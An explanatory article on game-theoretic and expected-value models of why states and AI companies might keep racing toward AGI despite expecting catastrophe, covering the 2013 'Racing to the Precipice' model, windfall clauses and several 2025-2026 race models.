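# Why rational actors may continue a race they expect to end in catastrophe

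## The argument for racing despite expected disaster

A race is a contest in which each side gains by reaching a technology or a position first, and can go faster by accepting more risk. Sometimes the risk is a catastrophe that would ruin all sides, whichever one caused it, such as a nuclear war or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Such a danger is a reason to slow down, but leaders have at times kept racing while privately rating the chance of disaster as high, reasoning that stopping would hand victory to a rival.

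In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon sorted the usual explanations for why wars recur despite the losses they cause into three. Leaders may irrationally neglect the losses, they may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, or they may rationally take the losses into account and still fight. The argument for racing assumes leaders of the third kind. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave an early version of the argument about machines of greater than human intelligence. He wrote that even governments "in deadly fear" of such machines would continue to pursue them, because forbidding an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

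### The steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A rival will go ahead whatever one's own side does.
2. Whoever finishes first gains a decisive advantage.
3. Losing to the rival would be very bad, perhaps nearly as bad as catastrophe.
4. Holding back would barely lower the total risk of catastrophe, because the rival's project carries much the same danger.
5. Racing is therefore the better gamble.

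Most recent writing on these steps concerns AI. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies backed calls to slow development. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that one obstacle to slowing down is each firm's belief that a rival will press ahead if it slows. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but in *Against racing to AGI* they reconstruct the argument that the race has a decisive prize. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On the racers' view, whoever controls AGI could dominate everyone else, so a nation's security depends on who gets it.

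The loser in such a contest suffers strategic defeat, meaning it survives but in a position subordinate to its rival. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid of the other side getting it first. The argument for racing draws much of its force from the size of the first-mover advantage, the gap between finishing first and finishing second.

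### A worked gamble

The conclusion that racing is the "better gamble" rests on expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 50 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* defines expected utility as the same kind of weighted average, where utility measures how much one prefers an outcome to the alternatives.

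*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reduces a race between two states to three outcomes for each: a safe win, a safe loss and catastrophe. The table shows three cases with invented probabilities, using illustrative values of 0, −60 and −100 for these outcomes respectively.

| Case | Choice | Catastrophe | Win | Defeat | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
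| Racing adds much risk | Hold back | 10% | 0% | 90% | −64 |
| | Race | 30% | 35% | 35% | −51 |
| Racing adds no risk | Hold back | 30% | 0% | 70% | −72 |
| | Race | 30% | 35% | 35% | −51 |
| Disaster likely either way | Hold back | 55% | 0% | 45% | −82 |
| | Race | 60% | 20% | 20% | −72 |

In the first case, racing adds much risk. If the leader holds back, only the rival continues, with a 10% chance of ruining everyone and a 90% chance of succeeding. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−60) = −64. If the leader races, the chance of ruin rises to 30%, and each side has a 35% chance of winning safely. The expected payoff is then 0.3 × (−100) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.35 × (−60) = −51. Racing is better by 13 points, even though it triples the chance of catastrophe.

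Racing comes out ahead because it cuts the chance of defeat by 55 percentage points, which is worth 0.55 × 60 = 33. The added risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if one races minus the chance if one holds back, is 20 percentage points. Racing is better as long as 20% of the badness of catastrophe is less than 33, so holding back becomes better once catastrophe is worse than −165. Holding back is also better if defeat is mild enough. With defeat at −30 and catastrophe still at −100, holding back has an expected value of −37 and racing −40.5.

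Now suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% whether or not one races. Catastrophe then subtracts the same amount from both options, so its size does not affect the comparison. Racing is 21 points better whether catastrophe is valued at −100 or −1,000,000. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar cancellation in a full game between two racers. Treating extinction as infinitely bad does not restore the case for restraint, at least within the ordinary expected-value calculation. If the rival's project carries any risk, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation cannot rank them.

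At 30%, though, the leader still thinks catastrophe probably won't happen. The strict form of the puzzle requires a leader who thinks it probably will. If the chance is instead 60% with racing and 55% with holding back, and the rest of the racing case is split evenly between victory and defeat, racing has an expected value of −72 and holding back −82. Racing remains the better choice unless catastrophe is worse than −300, five times as bad as defeat. A rational actor can therefore choose a course that will probably end in catastrophe, provided the alternative is almost as likely to end there, because only the 5 percentage points of added risk count against racing.

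A weakness of these calculations is that they treat the rival's behavior as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that most of the danger arises independently of one's own actions. They take no stand on what to do about an opponent who is certain to race no matter what, but reply that no real opponent is certain to, and that one's own restraint makes the opponent less likely to race. Even a modest effect can matter. In the earlier case where racing adds much risk, suppose that racing guarantees a race, that restraint may lead the rival to stop too, and that a mutual stop is as good as a win. Holding back is then the better choice even if the chance that the rival also stops is only just over one in five.

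Added risk can also be larger or smaller than a leader assumes. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the same assumptions that make superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) seem worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous, because they raise the odds of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. A 2023 essay in TIME describes the opposite worry, that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may take its place. For a leader who believes that, winning the race could lower the chance of catastrophe. The added risk is then negative, and there is nothing left to weigh against racing. Because this belief is convenient for anyone who already wants to race, there is reason to ask for evidence of it.

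### When both sides reason this way

The rival faces the same choice, and game theory is the study of choices that depend on each other. A player's best reply is the choice that serves that player best, given what the other does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own, though the outcome may still be bad for both.

Two games recur in the debate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts the story behind the name, in which two arrested robbers are held in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each gains by confessing, but both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and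 to race if the other races. Two hunters can take a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will help does better hunting a hare alone.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) shows that a small change can turn one kind of game into another. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. A player who starts the process gains 1. Each process also does some expected damage, which both players suffer equally. Each figure below is the payoff to one player.

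| Expected damage | Do the risks add up? | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Racing benefits both |
| 3/4 | Yes | 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | Yes | 0 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Racing hurts even the racer |
| 3/2 | No | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Stag hunt |

If the risks are not additive, either such processes ruin everyone or they never do, so a second one adds no danger. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies somewhere between the two assumptions. He compares the stag hunt to a house with two flats whose builder may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one tenant lights candles anyway, the other doesn't make the house any safer by abstaining and might as well enjoy them too.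 The example illustrates the premise that restraint barely lowers the total risk.

Habit is the best explanation Conitzer can think of for two sensible tenants ending up there. They always lit tiny candles and the house never burned, so they carry on when the shops have only large ones. He thinks players in that position ought to be able to coordinate on the safer choice, and the payoffs give some support to this. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side in a stag hunt gains by breaking a promise to stop, so credible assurance is enough. But with the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice only for a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back too.

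### Three senses of "rational"

People who call a race rational may mean that racing best serves one actor's aims given that actor's beliefs, that it is good for everyone involved, or that leaders actually reason this way. They often shift between these meanings. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard proof that racing can be each side's best choice even when the result is bad for both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat whether a country morally *ought* to race as a separate question. That depends on how much better its victory would be for the world, which national interest alone is not enough to determine.

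Whether leaders actually reason this way is an empirical question. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how people ought to choose means to their ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) notes that typical individuals have long been observed not to conform to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that superintelligence would kill everyone, think the game-theoretic explanation of AI developers' motives has a little truth but is overdone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they put more weight on engineers growing used to extreme risk and falling in love with hopeful ideas that are hard to test.

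Accepting a chance of catastrophe is also different from expecting one. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. That is an enormous risk to accept, but it still means he thinks things will probably go well. People who put the chance of disaster above 50 percent, and so expect it, are harder to find on the record.

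Leaders' private beliefs are even harder to establish, because a public warning can win attention or money and a public reassurance can calm investors or voters. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that what people say, what they tell themselves and what they actually anticipate can differ, so even a sincere estimate may not guide a leader's conduct. The decision to race does not reveal a leader's estimate of the total risk either. It depends on how much risk racing adds, so a leader who puts the total at 10% and one who puts it at 60% may both race.

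### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

These calculations leave out the money, effort and lives already spent. These are sunk costs, the same whether one continues or stops. Past work can legitimately affect the odds, since a side with a nearly finished weapon is more likely to finish first. But laboratory experiments have found that people often let the loss itself influence their decisions. Leaders have a particular reason to do so, because whoever orders a halt has to explain what the sacrifices were for.

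A state, treated as a single actor, weighs defeat against catastrophe for the whole country, but its leader may weigh the personal consequences instead. Suppose defeat would cost the leader office and perhaps life, making it as bad for the leader as catastrophe, at −100. In the case where racing adds much risk, holding back then comes to −100 for the leader and racing to −65, so racing is clearly better for the leader even though the choice was fairly close for the country. Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, argues that leaders whom others hold responsible for a civil war have this kind of incentive to "gamble for resurrection" by prolonging a losing fight in the hope of turning it around. In a note to *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon calls mechanisms that shield leaders from the costs of war very important in practice, though he sets them aside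 to study states as single actors.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms count only that loss. The economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

Employees have the strongest case for saying that their own restraint changes little, because the company will hire someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the position of a researcher who thinks that AI will probably destroy the world with or without their help, and who meanwhile earns a six- or seven-figure salary. But if an employee's departure would not lower the risk, it would not make the company lose the race either. Fear of a rival's victory is then no reason to stay, and the employee is left weighing pay, status and interesting problems against conscience. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic,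 resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a public statement, quoted by Conitzer, that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

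## A 2013 model of how rivalry erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each side chooses how dangerous its project is, whereas an expected-value calculation treats that danger as fixed. The eight-page report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published in *AI & Society* in 2016, became a starting point for later formal models of AI races.

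In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team switches on its AI.

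A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A leader who values victory at 0, defeat at −60 and catastrophe at −100 has an enmity of 0.6.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ, because a team's safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

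Armstrong and colleagues state this result with only a line or two of explanation. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later reached the same expression as a limiting case of a more general model, and also worked out what the loser does. With a lead of 0.2, the choices are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Second team's safety | Risk of disaster |
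|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In each row the second team loses so narrowly that the leader would lose the race if it took any more care. A team that never builds an AI can therefore still determine how dangerous the winner's AI is. The leader's advantage is the same in every row, so the risk rises from zero to 80% only because the teams mind losing more. The argument for racing assumes that defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe, and in this model that belief is itself a cause of the danger.

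### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over many possible races, in which each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. Their formulas give these risks of disaster, depending on what the teams know:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
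|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Risk falls as capability comes to matter more. When capability hardly matters (μ close to 0), the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Extra teams usually add danger because the runner-up tends to be closer behind. But in the last two rows, five teams that know only their own capabilities are slightly safer than two. Only a weak team takes risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

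Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that has no idea where it stands knows that cutting corners will probably not change who wins but will make any victory more dangerous. Hiding capabilities from rivals is safer in some races but not in others. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner emerges only when all of them are weak. If all capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to produce a reckless winner, which is why the risk in the last row is 1% with private knowledge and 22% with public knowledge. But when capability matters less and enmity is moderate, public knowledge is safer. With two teams, the risk is then 42%, compared with 56% when knowledge is private.

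Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this warning about public knowledge depends heavily on how much luck is involved. The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but in their version a lower score sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" when small leads settle it. In less decisive races, teams gain less by cutting corners, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge because a team that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up. In their plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge around the point where a 0.1 lead in score wins about 65% of the time.

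The article illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case fits the model loosely at best, because American officials were misled about their rival, while the states in the model are only uncertain. Much of what followed was also a build-up in numbers, which the article distinguishes from a race to a new technology.

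Secrecy looks even worse when racers can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause and resume at any time. If a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual pause more tempting. In the 2013 model, teams choose once and have no mutual pause to maintain, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how hard to compete.

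Sharing research has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that publish every finding immediately. None can then get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan cautions that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

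Recent models mostly agree with the 2013 paper about the effect of adding racers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it toward speed, and above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In Gan's model, extra laboratories also raise the total risk in the cases Gan calculates, although individual laboratories may slow down when each one brings its own danger.

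### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues fix disaster at 0 and victory at 1, so disaster is as bad as defeat when e = 1 and worse than defeat at any lower enmity. The model represents a worse disaster as a lower e. If the leader who valued defeat at −60 came to value catastrophe at −300 instead of −100, enmity would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety. Models from 2025 and 2026 vary the badness of catastrophe directly. The 2013 paper excludes cases in which teams hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

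A more serious limitation is that the model gives teams no way to stop. They all choose their safety levels at once, and one of them always builds the AI. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%. If the leader alone switched to complete safety, the second team would win with the safety of 0.2 it had already chosen, and the risk would rise to 80%. Within the model, racers are therefore right to object that restraint by one team can increase the risk.

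But this holds only because the second team cannot react to the leader's choice. If it saw that choice first, it could win with safety of just under 80% and would have no reason to take more risk. The risk would fall to about 20%. The leader would be almost no worse off, since at this level of enmity it values a rival's win with 80% safety as much as its own win with 40% safety. With a smaller lead, the leader would gain by letting the rival win.

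Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. But Gan finds that rivals slow only partly in response, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and a lasting mutual pause is not. At intermediate levels both racing and restraint are equilibria, so firms' expectations affect the outcome. When the hazard is high, firms no longer race without limit.

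States may also decline to use what they have built. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between great powers, a state that is behind deploys a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Companies can also have a selfish reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms rush to deploy, but can also lead them to hold back and learn from their rivals' experiments.

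The 2013 model may also make the race look safer than it is by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team's tests can cause accidents too, and when Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the states in their model generally took less care. Each state controlled only part of the total risk, so its own caution did less to reduce it.

Finally, in the 2013 model a team gives up as much speed as it gains in safety. Tight budgets may account for part of this trade-off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that where there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make AI safer, because they spend more on safety as well as on speed. Gan's calculations suggest that speed may be dangerous even with generous precautions. In an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, requiring every laboratory to put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers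 that chance only to 54%. A common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4%, because it stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and gives safety research time to catch up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a capable enough team could move just as fast without danger.

### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds. In each round a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or ignores them and moves faster. Every round brings a small profit, and the first team to finish takes a large prize. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. It may also be caught and earn nothing that round. Players copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium, which is perhaps closer to how an industry behaves.

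When the prize is close, the result depends on the chance of a setback. Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe teams then collect their shares of the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe teams would, so both are better off being unsafe if the chance of a setback is below 33%. But an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behavior tends to spread whenever the chance of a setback is below 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, because the teams would be better off if all were safe, yet they tend to become unsafe. Within this zone, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67% and a stag hunt above that.

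Retaliation helps little in a short race. A team that starts out safe and then copies its opponent falls behind in the first round and loses the prize. More competitors widen the dilemma zone, because it takes only one reckless team to beat the safe ones. If the prize is distant, the small profits matter more and safe behavior usually prevails, sometimes even where faster and riskier development would benefit everyone. Regulation that would help in a short race could therefore do harm in a long one.

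The setback in the main version ruins only the team that took the risk, so it resembles a failed product more than a catastrophe. Han and colleagues report that the thresholds for a short race stay the same when competitors share the damage. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds that unsafe behavior becomes much rarer when a few players have far more connections than the rest. But its simulations had at least 100 players, so the finding may not apply to a handful of leading companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a race of this type with human players.

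### Sharing the prize

If enmity causes the danger, making defeat less painful should reduce that danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the 2013 model with a windfall clause, a commitment by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The losing team gets some value from the donations, so it has less reason to compete to win. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize, and d measures how bad the teams consider the donation on the same scale as enmity, the effective enmity becomes e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

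With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and d = 0.2, a pledge of about 65% of the prize lowers effective enmity to 0.2 and eliminates the 60% risk of disaster. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87, even though it gives away most of the prize, because it is now certain to have a prize to share. The second team's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from such pledges under a wide range of conditions, that they usually have more reason to join in more dangerous races, and that they rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead.

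The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the losers have to trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay. They also assume that the winner can divide the prize. Profits are fairly easy to divide, but a state that fears military subordination would need a share of the winner's power, and a promise to share power would be much harder to believe.

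## Whether a worse catastrophe deters racers: game models of 2025 and 2026

Four models from 2025 and 2026 test whether the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe would stop a race, and their conclusions appear to conflict. In three of them, a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is bad enough or likely enough. In the fourth, by Tan, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when players deploy AGI. Most of the conflict comes from different assumptions about what the rival will do.

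### The temptation to break a mutual pause

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organization RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The payoffs depend on four numbers:

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
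- B is the value of coming second.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first against an accelerating rival. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of finishing first. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
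|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

Breaking a mutual pause raises a country's payoff from 60 to 76 before subtracting the expected loss c, so the country gains only if c is below 16. In general, the temptation to break the pause is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by the first-mover advantage. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this temptation exceeds c and a stag hunt if c is larger. In the stag hunt, neither country gains by accelerating first. Because c is an expected loss, it can be large even when catastrophe is unlikely. If accelerating brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, c exceeds 16 when the loss from catastrophe is greater than 160.

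*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a similar condition in terms of the probability of doom. In its model, winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and if neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, and both sides then lose |D|. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − q|D|. If q exceeds W/(W + |D|), this is negative and neither side wants to break a mutual pause. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

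The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash argued that nuclear-style deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. By the post's formula, the threshold is 50% or higher only if doom is no worse than victory is good. The formula leaves out how bad defeat would be, because a side that breaks a mutual pause is not escaping defeat when its rival has stopped.

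In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A racing state is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck is involved. With equal rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82% of the time instead of 50%. If a safe win is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −C, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and keeping the pause is worth 0.5. A mutual pause is therefore stable if C is at least about 1.6, meaning that catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

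A state that chooses "pause" in this model can still win, so the choice is closer to one between reckless development and development slow enough to be safe. If both states halted completely, neither would get the prize, as in the LessWrong post.

### When the rival will race anyway

All of these thresholds apply only when the rival holds back. If the rival in Abraham and colleagues' example accelerates, a country gets 60 − c by accelerating too and 44 − c by staying at the baseline pace, so accelerating gains it 16 whatever the value of c. In the LessWrong post, a side whose rival builds expects −q|D| if it also builds, because its equal chances of victory and defeat cancel out. If it holds back, it expects −(1 − q)W − q|D|. The doom term is the same in both cases, so building is better by (1 − q)W, which is zero only if doom is certain.

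Tan makes this situation the basis of a whole model, in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment, I, and wins a prize, V, if its AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. The probability of alignment is π. If the AI is misaligned, both players suffer ruin, which costs each of them D. The second player gets a share S of any prize. The expected payoffs are:

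- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Being first is better than being second once the prize exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). With an investment (I) of 10, an alignment chance (π) of 0.5 and no prize for second place (S = 0), players deploy for any prize above 20, however bad ruin is.

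The first player needs a much larger prize to break even than to choose deployment. The break-even prize is (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 120 if the loss from ruin is 100 and 1,020 if the loss is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the deployment and break-even thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With a prize of 60 and a loss from ruin of 100, deploying has an expected value of −30, but letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −50.

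The suicide region grows as ruin gets worse, as Tan says, but the players do not become more eager to race. In both examples they deploy at any prize above 20, and a worse ruin only makes more of those deployments bad bets.

Tan's break-even point is also the threshold that a player would use if its rival were never going to deploy. At a prize of 60, such a player would hold back if ruin cost more than 40. Read this way, the four models largely agree:

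| Model and example | Restraint is best if the rival holds back and | Restraint is best if the rival races and |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, values above | catastrophe costs over 16 | never |
| The LessWrong post, doom 9 times as bad as winning is good | doom is over 10% likely | never, unless doom is certain |
| Tan, prize of 60 | ruin costs over 40 | never |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | catastrophe is over 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good | it is over 8.9 times as bad |

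Tan similarly explains the difference from Abraham and colleagues by noting that they study countries that have yet to choose whether to race, whereas Tan takes the opponent's acceleration as given. Abraham and colleagues state that in every game they analyze, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

But a leader is seldom certain what the rival will do, and this uncertainty makes the size of the catastrophe matter somewhat again. In Abraham and colleagues' example, accelerating gains the leader 16 whatever the rival does, but causes the catastrophe, a loss of c, only if the rival holds back. Holding back is therefore better if the probability that the rival will hold back is greater than 16/c, which is 50% if c is 32 but only 10% if c is 160. A worse catastrophe deters racers by reducing how much they need to trust each other. Tan's result describes the extreme case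 in which they don't trust each other at all.

In the LessWrong post's model, fear of losing makes a pause harder to reach but doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

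### When one side's restraint changes the danger

Cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whether or not a state joins the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model the danger differs slightly, which is why the last cell of the table contains a number. If two equal states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning, and its win would be safe, so the total risk falls to 12.3%. The pausing state gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by 2.7 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

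Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that figure to about 2.2, because speed is then less decisive and racing gives a smaller advantage. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of races in which both make the same choice, the model's formulas imply that it would pause even against a racing rival once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The state behind would keep racing against a paused leader until catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds "Subversion", because the laggard uses the leader's caution to try to overtake.

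In this model, greater danger makes it easier for states to leave the race together but harder for one to leave alone. Raising the risk in these formulas from 15% to 60% represents leaders who expect disaster. A mutual pause is then stable however mild the catastrophe, because racing greatly reduces the expected value of winning. But a state facing a racer does better by pausing alone only if catastrophe is about 133 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that accepts more danger gains more speed in the model, so a cautious state would have almost no chance of winning against such a reckless rival.

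Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't measure how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat, and their thresholds depend on that.

Restraint achieves much more if each project is dangerous in its own right. The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom, though its author notes in a reply to a comment that the conclusion changes if a loser's AI can cause it too. Suppose the two projects carry entirely separate risks and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Holding back is then the best reply even to a racer once each project has more than an 11% chance of causing doom. A mutual pause is stable from 10%, so the players need to trust each other only when that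 chance is between 10% and 11%. In Abraham and colleagues' example, a country should stay at the baseline pace if joining an accelerating rival would raise the shared cost by more than 16. They mention risks that grow with a second racer as a possible extension of their model.

Polborn (2025) makes the opposite assumption in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version alone determines the chance of catastrophe. A player who is more careful than the most reckless rival becomes weaker without making anyone safer. Everyone being as reckless as possible is therefore always an equilibrium.

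Better equilibria may also exist, and in those a worse catastrophe does make players more careful. In one of Polborn's examples, two players compete in a contest where small advantages are highly decisive, and the gain from victory is a tenth of the loss from catastrophe. The risk in the best equilibrium is about 42%. If the gain is only a hundredth of the loss, Polborn's formula gives 7%. Which equilibrium the players reach matters even more than the size of the catastrophe, and Polborn notes that only the best one would remain if the players moved one after another.

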